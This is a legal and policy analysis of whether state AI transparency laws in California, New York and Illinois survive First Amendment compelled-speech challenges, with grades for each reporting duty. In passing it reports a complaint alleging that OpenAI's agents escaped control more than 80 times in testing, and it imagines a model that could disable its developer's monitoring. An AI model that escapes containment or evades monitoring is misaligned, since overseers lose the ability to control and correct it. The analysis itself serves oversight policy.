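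Reports of **existing test results** are the most likely to survive because the developer already has the results and can describe them in its own words. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit upheld a duty to disclose "factual information on emissions generated through the reporting entities' own operations", as WilmerHale quotes the opinion. A developer's score on its own test is much the same kind of information. The practical weakness is that each developer chooses its own test, so two companies' scores may not be comparable.

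**State-prescribed tests** would fix that. Carmakers already measure fuel economy by a federal procedure and print the result on a window label, so buyers can compare cars. An order to run a test regulates conduct, and only the order to publish the score compels speech. But a developer could object to publishing a number it considers meaningless. If many experts agreed, the score would start to look controversial. A state could reduce that risk by choosing tests that several developers already use and replacing them when they go out of date.

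**Existing policies** come a close third. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the judges who ruled against California in *X Corp.* suggested that a law could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The limit to existing policies matters because a company that publishes whatever policy it has is reporting a fact about itself, whereas one that must write a policy on ten topics has to take positions it may never have considered. In New York this design might rank second, because the Second Circuit has said that what a company's policies are is a matter of fact, however controversial their content.

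**Required risk judgements** rank well below these three. WilmerHale quotes the Ninth Circuit's objection that California's climate risk law made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question". A question about the chance of an AI catastrophe could face the same objection. This design still ranks above a state-written warning because the developer can choose its answer.

**State-written warnings** are the least likely to survive. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that California's social media warnings are subjective and probably violate the right not to express a state-sponsored viewpoint. The same argument would apply to a warning about biological weapons. In the glyphosate case, the Ninth Circuit also held that California had less burdensome ways to convey its message than making businesses do it.

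The warning ranks below the risk judgement because the facts about AI and epidemics are not settled. If they were, as with the dangers of smoking, the warning would arguably rank higher, since a developer can copy out a sentence without forming any opinion, and readers may realise that the words are the state's. Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a badly designed law can create a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend, which is a good reason not to try a doubtful warning first.

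### Punishing false claims instead

The current laws ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they also ban large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A law containing only these bans would not compel developers to say anything.

A ban on false claims about a model would still restrict speech, and the First Amendment protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. But the justices distinguished such lies from ordinary fraud, and *Central Hudson* allows states to ban misleading commercial speech. A state could therefore safely punish a developer that told customers its model had passed a virology test it never took.

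The prohibition is less likely to survive a challenge when it is applied outside advertising and product documents. Suppose a chief executive writes in a newspaper that fears of AI-made viruses are absurd, and the attorney general considers this misleading. The article is part of a political debate, but good faith alone is not a defence under the current laws, so an honest but careless claim could bring a fine. A judge might require proof that the executive knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, as courts do when public officials sue for libel.

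A false-statement rule can apply to opinions too. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned a company that told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk is low" could mislead customers if the developer had run no tests. *Omnicare* interpreted a securities statute, so it is a model for an AI law but not direct authority.

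This design can't make a developer publish anything. A developer that publishes nothing about viruses can't mislead anyone about them, and a cautious lawyer might recommend that. The current laws address this by combining the prohibition with a duty to publish risk judgements, but then a developer must state an opinion on a disputed subject and may have to prove to a court that the opinion was reasonable. The prohibition works much better with a duty to publish test results, because a court can check a score against the developer's records.

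### Letting the government test and publish

If a government agency tests a model and publishes the score, the agency is speaking rather than the developer, so the compelled speech objection mostly disappears. Federal officials do something similar when they crash-test cars and publish star ratings. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes results from its tests of advanced models.

The Ninth Circuit's glyphosate and Scope 3 rulings favour creating a government testing office, because in both cases the court counted it against California that the state could have supplied the information itself. A testing office therefore avoids a problem that could lead a court to strike down a reporting law under strict scrutiny.

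Developers can still face compulsion in two ways. First, a law could make them publish the government's assessment of their models, much as federal law requires carmakers to print the government's star ratings on the window sticker. Second, the agency may need access to an unreleased model, or help from engineers who can switch off its refusals. An order to provide access mainly regulates conduct, but an order to answer the agency's questions compels speech to the government.

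Access also raises a Fourth Amendment question about searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An AI testing law should give developers that chance before inspectors arrive.

Government testing is a good check on developers' reports, but if it replaced them, the public would lose any information the agency didn't have the staff, money or access to find. An agency that tests one version of a model in March may miss a change made in April that the developer would know about.

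### Sending in an auditor

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Giving an auditor access isn't speech, so the part of the law vulnerable to a compelled speech challenge is the requirement that a company publish the auditor's opinion of it.

Illinois could keep most of the benefit by having the auditor send its report to the state, which would then publish a redacted version. *Riley* partly supports this approach. The developer would have to cooperate with a critic but would not have to publish the criticism.

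The law could also require developers to publish facts about the audit. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes an earlier California draft that would have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, how long they had it, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. A statement such as "The laboratory had the model for five days and could not test it with refusals removed" is factual, and it helps readers judge how far to trust a reassuring result. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

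The timing of audits also matters, because auditors need time to agree on standards that could answer the objection that their judgments are subjective. Amendments to the California draft would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow, whereas Illinois starts in 2028. Financial auditors also express opinions, but they apply detailed accounting rules that courts and investors know well.

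### Reports as a condition of federal contracts

The federal government could ask for reports when it buys AI. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline, so this looks like bargaining rather than compulsion. But a large contract can be hard to refuse, and courts limit what the government may demand in return.

That limit is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. The most useful case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that condition 6–2. The government could choose what to fund, but it could not use the funding to control what the groups said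 outside the programme.

A government buyer can obtain by contract a risk judgement that a state would struggle to compel by statute. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to buy a model for its hospitals, for example, it could require the seller to provide virology and cybersecurity results for that model with little legal risk. It could also ask privately whether the seller considers the model safe to connect to patient records, because the answer concerns the product it is buying.

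Publication requirements are harder to defend. A requirement to post the purchased model's test results would probably survive, since the results help patients and staff understand a system the government has paid for. A requirement to report on every model the company makes would reach well beyond the contract. A requirement to adopt and publish the position that AI threatens humanity would closely resemble the condition the Court struck down in 2013.

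The doctrine matters less where the government could have imposed the duty directly. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), universities risked losing federal funds unless their law schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court upheld the condition because Congress could have required that access without offering money. If Congress can require all developers to publish test results, it can also put that duty in a contract. The doctrine would mainly limit demands for general opinions about AI risk, which are also the hardest to impose by statute.

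Federal contract terms bind only companies that sell to the government. They could also reduce public reporting. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law does not apply when it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a contract that required a model's test results to be kept secret might override the developer's duty under California law to publish them.

### Redrafting a vulnerable clause

A legislature could save much of a weak clause by changing what the developer must say. Consider this invented example, which is blunter than the current laws:

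> A developer shall assess the catastrophic risk that each of its models poses and publish the assessment.

A developer could object that it must form an opinion about a forecast, use the state's category, and publish that opinion even if it sells nothing. The first redraft replaces the opinion with results:

> A developer shall publish the results of any test it has run of a model's knowledge of virology or toxic chemistry, or of the model's ability to break into computer systems.

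This design meets the objection to compelled opinions and removes the loaded phrase "catastrophic risk". But the public doesn't get the developer's view of how likely harm is, or any information about abilities the developer didn't test. A drafter could add "or state that it ran none", which would still require only a fact. That addition carries some risk under *X Corp.*, where even a "not applicable" answer troubled the judges.

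The second redraft ties the report to a product:

> Before offering a model to customers in this state, a developer shall publish those results with the model's documentation.

The report now appears where a customer might look for it, which helps the state argue that it is commercial speech. A serious drawback is that the clause no longer covers models that a company uses only internally, or a model so dangerous that the developer decides not to release it.

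Next, the drafter deals with the objection that a bare score misleads people:

> For each result, the developer shall state the model version, the type and number of tasks, the attempts allowed, and whether safeguards were on. It may add any comment, including that the test is a poor measure of danger.

Readers can now see what the score measured, and nobody should mistake publication for agreement with the state. But the report is longer and more complicated. A developer could also surround an alarming score with ten pages of reassurance, though a ban on misleading statements would discourage the worst cases.

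A confidential annex can then recover some of what the first redraft removed:

> A developer that has assessed the likelihood of serious harm from the model shall send the state a copy of that assessment. The state shall keep it confidential.

This design answers the objection to publishing the opinion and reduces the risk to trade secrets. It does not fully avoid the problem in *NetChoice*, where the opinions were also confidential. But the developer would hand over a document it already had, while the law in that case required businesses to prepare new assessments. The public still can't see the judgement, and the state receives nothing if the developer never made one.

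Finally, the drafter should put the annex in a separate section and state that the publication duty still applies if the annex is struck down. The report loses no information this way, and a court that objects to the annex can block it and leave the publication duty in place.

Under the original clause, readers might have learned that a company expects a few dangerous users a year and considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the redraft, they learn that the model answered 70 of 100 virology questions with its refusals removed, that trained virologists averaged 45, and perhaps that the company thinks written tests overstate practical skill. The redraft is much easier to defend, but readers have to judge for themselves how serious the risk is.

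### Findings, disagreement and severability

SB 53's findings mention protecting consumers and advancing "accountability, competition, and public trust". The references to consumers and competition help connect the law with commerce. But a finding is only the legislature's own statement, so before it votes, a legislature should also put evidence in the record that voluntary reports have gaps and that people would use the missing results.

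A legislature can also use its findings to explain a law's gaps. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose serious risks in the future and that it might then need to pass further legislation. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the size thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The finding and the annual review help the state answer a complaint about exemptions, though a judge applying strict scrutiny might ask why the state didn't act sooner.

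Officials' criticism of their own bills can become evidence too. When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The quotation is weaker evidence now because later amendments replaced the text she criticised, but a challenger could still use it against any vague wording that remains.

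A law should also say that a developer may disagree with a test or with the state's description of a danger. None of the three statutes forbids this, but an express right would make it harder to claim that the state has forced a company to express views it doesn't hold. The New York State Senate's text has a related provision, which preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. As with the Scope 1 and 2 rules, the state's defense is stronger if a company doesn't have to accept blame.

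A law with a severability clause still needs careful drafting, so that the remaining requirements make sense if a court strikes one out. Morrison Foerster expects California to lose all of SB 253 if Scope 3 isn't severable. SB 53 has a severability clause, but striking out one requirement could leave another unclear. One item in the transparency report is a summary of risk assessments, and the next is "the results of those assessments". If a judge struck out the first item, "those assessments" would refer to something no longer in the list. New York's version has a similar cross-reference.

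A judge could probably get around this by blocking enforcement of the first item while leaving its words in place. But California courts ask whether the rest of a statute still makes grammatical sense, whether it works alone, and whether the legislature would have wanted it. Writing "the results of any capability test" would avoid the argument.

### How the current laws score

The grades below are assessments based on the rulings available on 5 December 2026, and no court has endorsed them. They use the ranking above, adjusted for each law's wording and the court likely to hear a challenge. An A means that a duty would very probably survive, a B that it probably would, a C that the outcome is close to even, a D that it would probably fail, and an E that it would very probably fail. None of these laws contains an E-grade duty, such as a requirement to give a disputed warning in the state's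 words.

| Duty | California SB 53 (assessment) | New York RAISE Act (assessment) | Illinois SB 315 (assessment) | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | A | A | A | The Supreme Court limits commercial speech to literal proposals of a sale |
| Results of risk assessments | B | B | B | An attorney general demands conclusions as well as measurements |
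| Summary of risk assessments | D | C | D | An appeals court treats judgements about a particular model as commercial speech |
| Role of outside evaluators and other steps taken | B | B | B | A court holds that facts about a company's procedures aren't commercial speech |
| Safety framework | C | B | C | Evidence shows whether customers use frameworks to choose models |
| Reasons for changing the framework | C | C | C | More courts accept or reject the Fifth Circuit's view that a company's reasons are facts |
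| Confidential internal-use assessments | D | C | C | An appeals court decides whether non-political filings face strict scrutiny |
| Incident reports | B | B | B | Evidence shows that the state does not use the reports |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | B | B | B | A state seeks a penalty for a statement made in political debate |
| Registration | None | A | A | An agency uses registration to delay or prevent a model's release |
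| Published audit report | None | None | D | Auditors adopt recognised standards, or the state publishes the reports itself |

The B for test results applies only if "results" means measurements. If an attorney general insists that a developer also say whether the results are acceptable, the developer is being required to judge risk, and the requirement deserves a lower grade.

Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the official who can sue a developer will also receive its account of what went wrong. This gives developers more reason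 to challenge the part of the report that explains why an incident qualifies, though it doesn't make the reporting duty unconstitutional.

New York's registration duty mostly covers routine details like names, addresses, contacts and major owners. But the filing must also contain any other information the state office requires, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. If the office demanded a statement that the model was safe, or delayed a filing until it approved of the contents, registration would become close to a licence to release a model.

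The same office could also strengthen the law through its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. A rule could define "results" as measurements with their test conditions and state that developers need not add a conclusion about risk. That would probably raise New York's grade for test results to an A without new legislation.

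## Does the risk of litigation change what developers are asked to measure?

Litigation could reduce what the public learns about dangerous AI models in two ways. Lawmakers who expect a court to strike down a reporting requirement may ask for less. Developers who expect a plaintiff to quote their reports may run fewer tests or describe the results more cautiously. There is little sign that free speech concerns shaped the current state laws, though they have begun to shape advice about future ones. Liability does give developers a reason to be cautious, but its effect on their testing and reporting is harder to observe.

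### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would mostly have regulated what developers did rather than what they said. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that it would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, hire an auditor, and be able to shut the model down, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

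Opponents of SB 1047 raised the First Amendment, but they didn't complain of compelled speech. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that computer code is speech and that the bill restrained it in advance. As that page describes it, the bill also required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that a model had no hazardous capability. This is clearly a compelled statement about risk, but the trade group objected that developers could not make it honestly and that it threatened them with prison.

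In his veto message, Newsom said he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", and that he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He did not mention free speech.

SB 53 then replaced most of the duties to act with duties to report. Anthropic praised it for choosing disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." A legislature worried mainly about compelled speech would hardly have made that change, because a ban on releasing unsafe models doesn't compel speech.

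The bill shrank again between July and September 2025. The version that Bennett analysed in July, including the amendments its author had accepted, asked for much more than the final law does:

| What the July draft asked for | Fact or judgement? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the evidence supports the developer's stated results | Judgement | Cut |
| Why the developer decided to release the model | Its own reasons | Cut |
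| Whether the model had reached a capability threshold | Often a fact | Cut from the report on each model |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Mostly fact | Cut |
| Whether the developer could promptly shut its models down | Fact | Cut |
| How long outside testers had the model, and under what limits | Fact | Reduced to the extent of their involvement |
| Public assessments of risk from internal use | Judgement | Replaced by confidential summaries |
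| Results of risk assessments | Results, judgement or both | Kept as a summary, alongside a summary of the assessments themselves |

The drafters cut factual disclosures as readily as judgements. They removed the answer about shutting models down, which is about as factual as a disclosure can be, and kept the summary of risk assessments. If they had been trying to protect the bill from a compelled speech challenge, they would have done the opposite.

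Industry lobbying explains the cuts better than the risk of litigation does. According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had asked them to rely on existing model cards and require "only a high-level summary of evaluations". The final law requires summaries and lets developers use a system card. The coalition also wanted the ban on false statements to cover only deliberate or reckless ones, and it got an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. By September, the Chamber and two allied trade groups had thanked the bill's author for reducing the detail required in frameworks and for moving to summaries.

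Immature measurement was also a real concern. CalChamber (2024) reported that a group of researchers opposing SB 1047 had that year criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Bennett quotes public comments that evaluators lacked common standards and access to models. These problems help explain why California first delayed compulsory audits until 2030 and then dropped them, but not why a company no longer has to say how long its testers had access to the model.

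Cost mostly affected who had to report. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The state's own costs were comparatively small. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimated the Justice Department's share at about $2 million a year for eight staff.

Bennett's analysis reprints the opponents' objections at length. They concern vagueness, security, trade secrets and liability, and none cites the First Amendment. Legislative staff were aware of the issue. The Daily Journal reports that a committee analysis of another California bill described *X Corp.* as "particularly instructive". Lawmakers may have received private legal advice about SB 53, so the lack of First Amendment objections doesn't prove that the issue had no effect on the bill. But it is some evidence, because staff were discussing the same precedent elsewhere.

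### New York's bargain

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's. One industry-backed group had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state, and a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had just attacked one of the bill's sponsors in an advertisement. An anonymous source guessed that the fund had scared Hochul. Her spokeswoman said donations had no effect on her decisions.

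In the debate over New York's AI safety bill, neither the lobbyists, Governor Kathy Hochul nor the bill's sponsors blamed the courts. The lobbyists reasonably argued that companies need uniform state rules (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). Hochul complained that the bill lacked specificity. The sponsors blamed the industry, and their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

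The terms of the compromise support the same conclusion. The sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe releases, which regulated conduct. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that in return they won a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a requirement that frameworks describe safety measures in "detail". Together, these changes make the law compel more speech and compel it sooner. In 2026, when xAI's challenge to California's training data law was already in court, Illinois went further by requiring companies to publish audits.

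Free speech law therefore seems to have had little effect on the three statutes, but it will probably have more on the next ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators in June 2026 to ask for facts rather than judgements, and *Sanchez* has since made that advice more persuasive. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI would probably lose, but that a win for the company could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency" to Congress and the states.

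### What Europe asks for

The European Union shows what regulators ask for when they don't have to satisfy the First Amendment. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks for several things that the American laws do not:

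| What the Code asks a developer to do | Closest duty in California, New York or Illinois |
|---|---|
| Estimate how likely and how severe each major harm is | Summarise whatever risk assessment it made |
| Decide whether the risks of a model are acceptable, with a safety margin, and justify going ahead | Describe in general how it makes release decisions |
| Say what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification | None |
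| Estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk | None |
| Assess the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation | None, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out |
| Test as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would | None |
| Use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Say how far outside evaluators took part; Illinois also requires audits of compliance |
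| Include random samples of test questions and answers | None |

The first four are mostly judgements or forecasts, which American courts treat with the most suspicion. The last is factual, and a state could probably require it, with dangerous answers redacted.

The comparison is imperfect. The full European report goes to a regulator, the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. European courts also protect free expression, but they generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate rather than presuming that a law compelling speech is invalid. And California's July draft would have required companies to justify releasing a model, but lawmakers removed that duty after industry objections, before any AI developer had sued over a transparency law. The First Amendment doesn't explain most of the gap between the two systems, but it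 could make the gap harder to close.

California could narrow its reporting requirement by asking for a copy of the developer's European report, which would take little extra work because the report is already written. A developer could still object that it wrote those opinions to satisfy one government and would now have to give them to another. xAI would be an awkward plaintiff because it signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice while declining to sign the rest. But agreeing to report to the EU does not waive its right to refuse to report to California.

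### When a test result becomes evidence

A developer that tests a model thoroughly may be creating evidence against itself. The model that scored 55 on a virology test with its refusals in place scored 82 under the most thorough testing. If the company released it with filters, someone bypassed them, and people died as a result, the victims' lawyers would show the jury the score of 82. If the company had only run the test that produced the 55, the lawyers would have to prove that it should have tested more thoroughly.

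The current laws leave room for that choice. Because they don't name any test, a company can report less by planning to test less.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, shows how a state can use a developer's own knowledge against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models were dangerous, broke its own policies, and misled the public about how it monitored and isolated models during tests. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Florida similarly accused the company in June of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" (Fortune (2026)). Such suits might lead a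 cautious lawyer to conclude that a company should write fewer warnings and make fewer promises.

The complaint's criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments could directly affect testing, because thorough capability testing often requires removing them. If courts treated the removal itself as a fault, developers would have a reason to test only the safer version and report the lower score. California's better argument is that OpenAI removed the safeguards in an environment that couldn't contain the models. A ruling on that ground would encourage developers to test more securely rather than test less.

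The suit also gives developers a reason to monitor their models, because under California's theory a company that doesn't is at fault too. The state says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also holds OpenAI's thin answers to subpoenas against the company. These are untested allegations about an accident during testing, so they show how a plaintiff might use a developer's records, but not that any developer has cut back on measurement.

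Economic theory supports the worry. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, models companies that choose how much to learn about their products. In the model, companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. A duty to disclose therefore gives buyers more of the information a company has, but may reduce how much the company learns. The same holds when companies are liable only for carelessness. The difference disappears under strict liability, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes, regardless of what it knew, gains nothing by hiding a risk.

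The evidence from other industries is less direct. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that publishing death rates from heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to operate on healthier patients, while sicker patients did worse. This suggests that an AI developer might choose test scenarios in which its model behaves well, but not that it would run fewer tests. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that cigarette companies had an understanding to avoid some research on smoking and health in their own laboratories, though no disclosure law caused this. No known study examines whether AI reporting laws have reduced testing.

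Bennett explains that California's expert group, which Newsom convened after his veto, drew a different lesson from tobacco. It wanted AI companies to disclose their internal research so that they could not conceal what they knew, as cigarette makers had. But companies can disclose only research they have done. A duty to publish the results of tests already run is the design most likely to survive a free speech challenge and also the easiest to avoid, because a developer can choose not to test. Requiring particular tests would fix that but carry slightly more legal risk.

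A state could also limit how plaintiffs use the reports. Congress bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI reports would reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant, but it would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. New York takes a milder approach and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

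Liability can also make a company's wording vaguer. A company that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, and a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to add a particular filter above a score of 85. By February 2026, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). Anthropic was less candid in its public estimate of its research speed than in its private one, but there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

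A developer worried about deception claims would rather publish numbers than conclusions, and a legislature worried about compelled speech would also rather ask for numbers. California's complaint challenges OpenAI's general assurances of safety. A state would find it harder to call an accurate score misleading if the company had described the test.

### Numbers or judgements?

The trouble is that the conclusions may matter more. Imagine that a developer could make either of these statements:

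- "Our released model answered 70 of 100 virology questions correctly."
- "A stronger model, which we have not released, writes much of our security software. If it disabled our monitoring, we might not notice."

A state could probably require the first, while a law requiring the second would probably face strict scrutiny in California. But a legislator trying to prevent a catastrophe would learn far more from the second.

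In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which Bennett quotes, OpenAI wrote that the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected later models to cross its high-risk threshold soon. Readers could not have learned of that expectation from a single test score.

Defenders of narrow reporting can reply that outsiders can make these judgements themselves if they have the right numbers. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked 190 requests for help with dangerous viruses last year, and that the filter catches 95 percent of such requests in tests. An outsider can work out that users probably made about 200 requests and that about 10 got through. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, but so would the developer's own. Outsiders also have less reason to play down the danger, and they can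 check one another's work. Bennett makes the related point that capability thresholds let outside experts test a model against the developer's own standard.

That reply is convincing for misuse of a released model. It is much weaker for models a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't test them and the current laws keep the risk summaries confidential. The reply also depends on the developer publishing enough numbers. Without the filter's success rate, readers can't tell whether the 190 blocked requests were nearly all of the attempts or only a small share.

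Some information about loss of control can be reported as a number, though. OpenAI's 80 or more incidents are past events in its own operations, so a count of them is more like a company's Scope 1 emissions than a forecast. A state could require developers to publish such a count every year, with a definition of losing control and the total number of test runs, since 80 failures in 1,000 runs would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million. The count would not describe a product on sale, so the state would have to rely on *Sanchez*'s reasoning about investors to call it commercial speech. It also wouldn't show what the company's engineers expect the next model to do.
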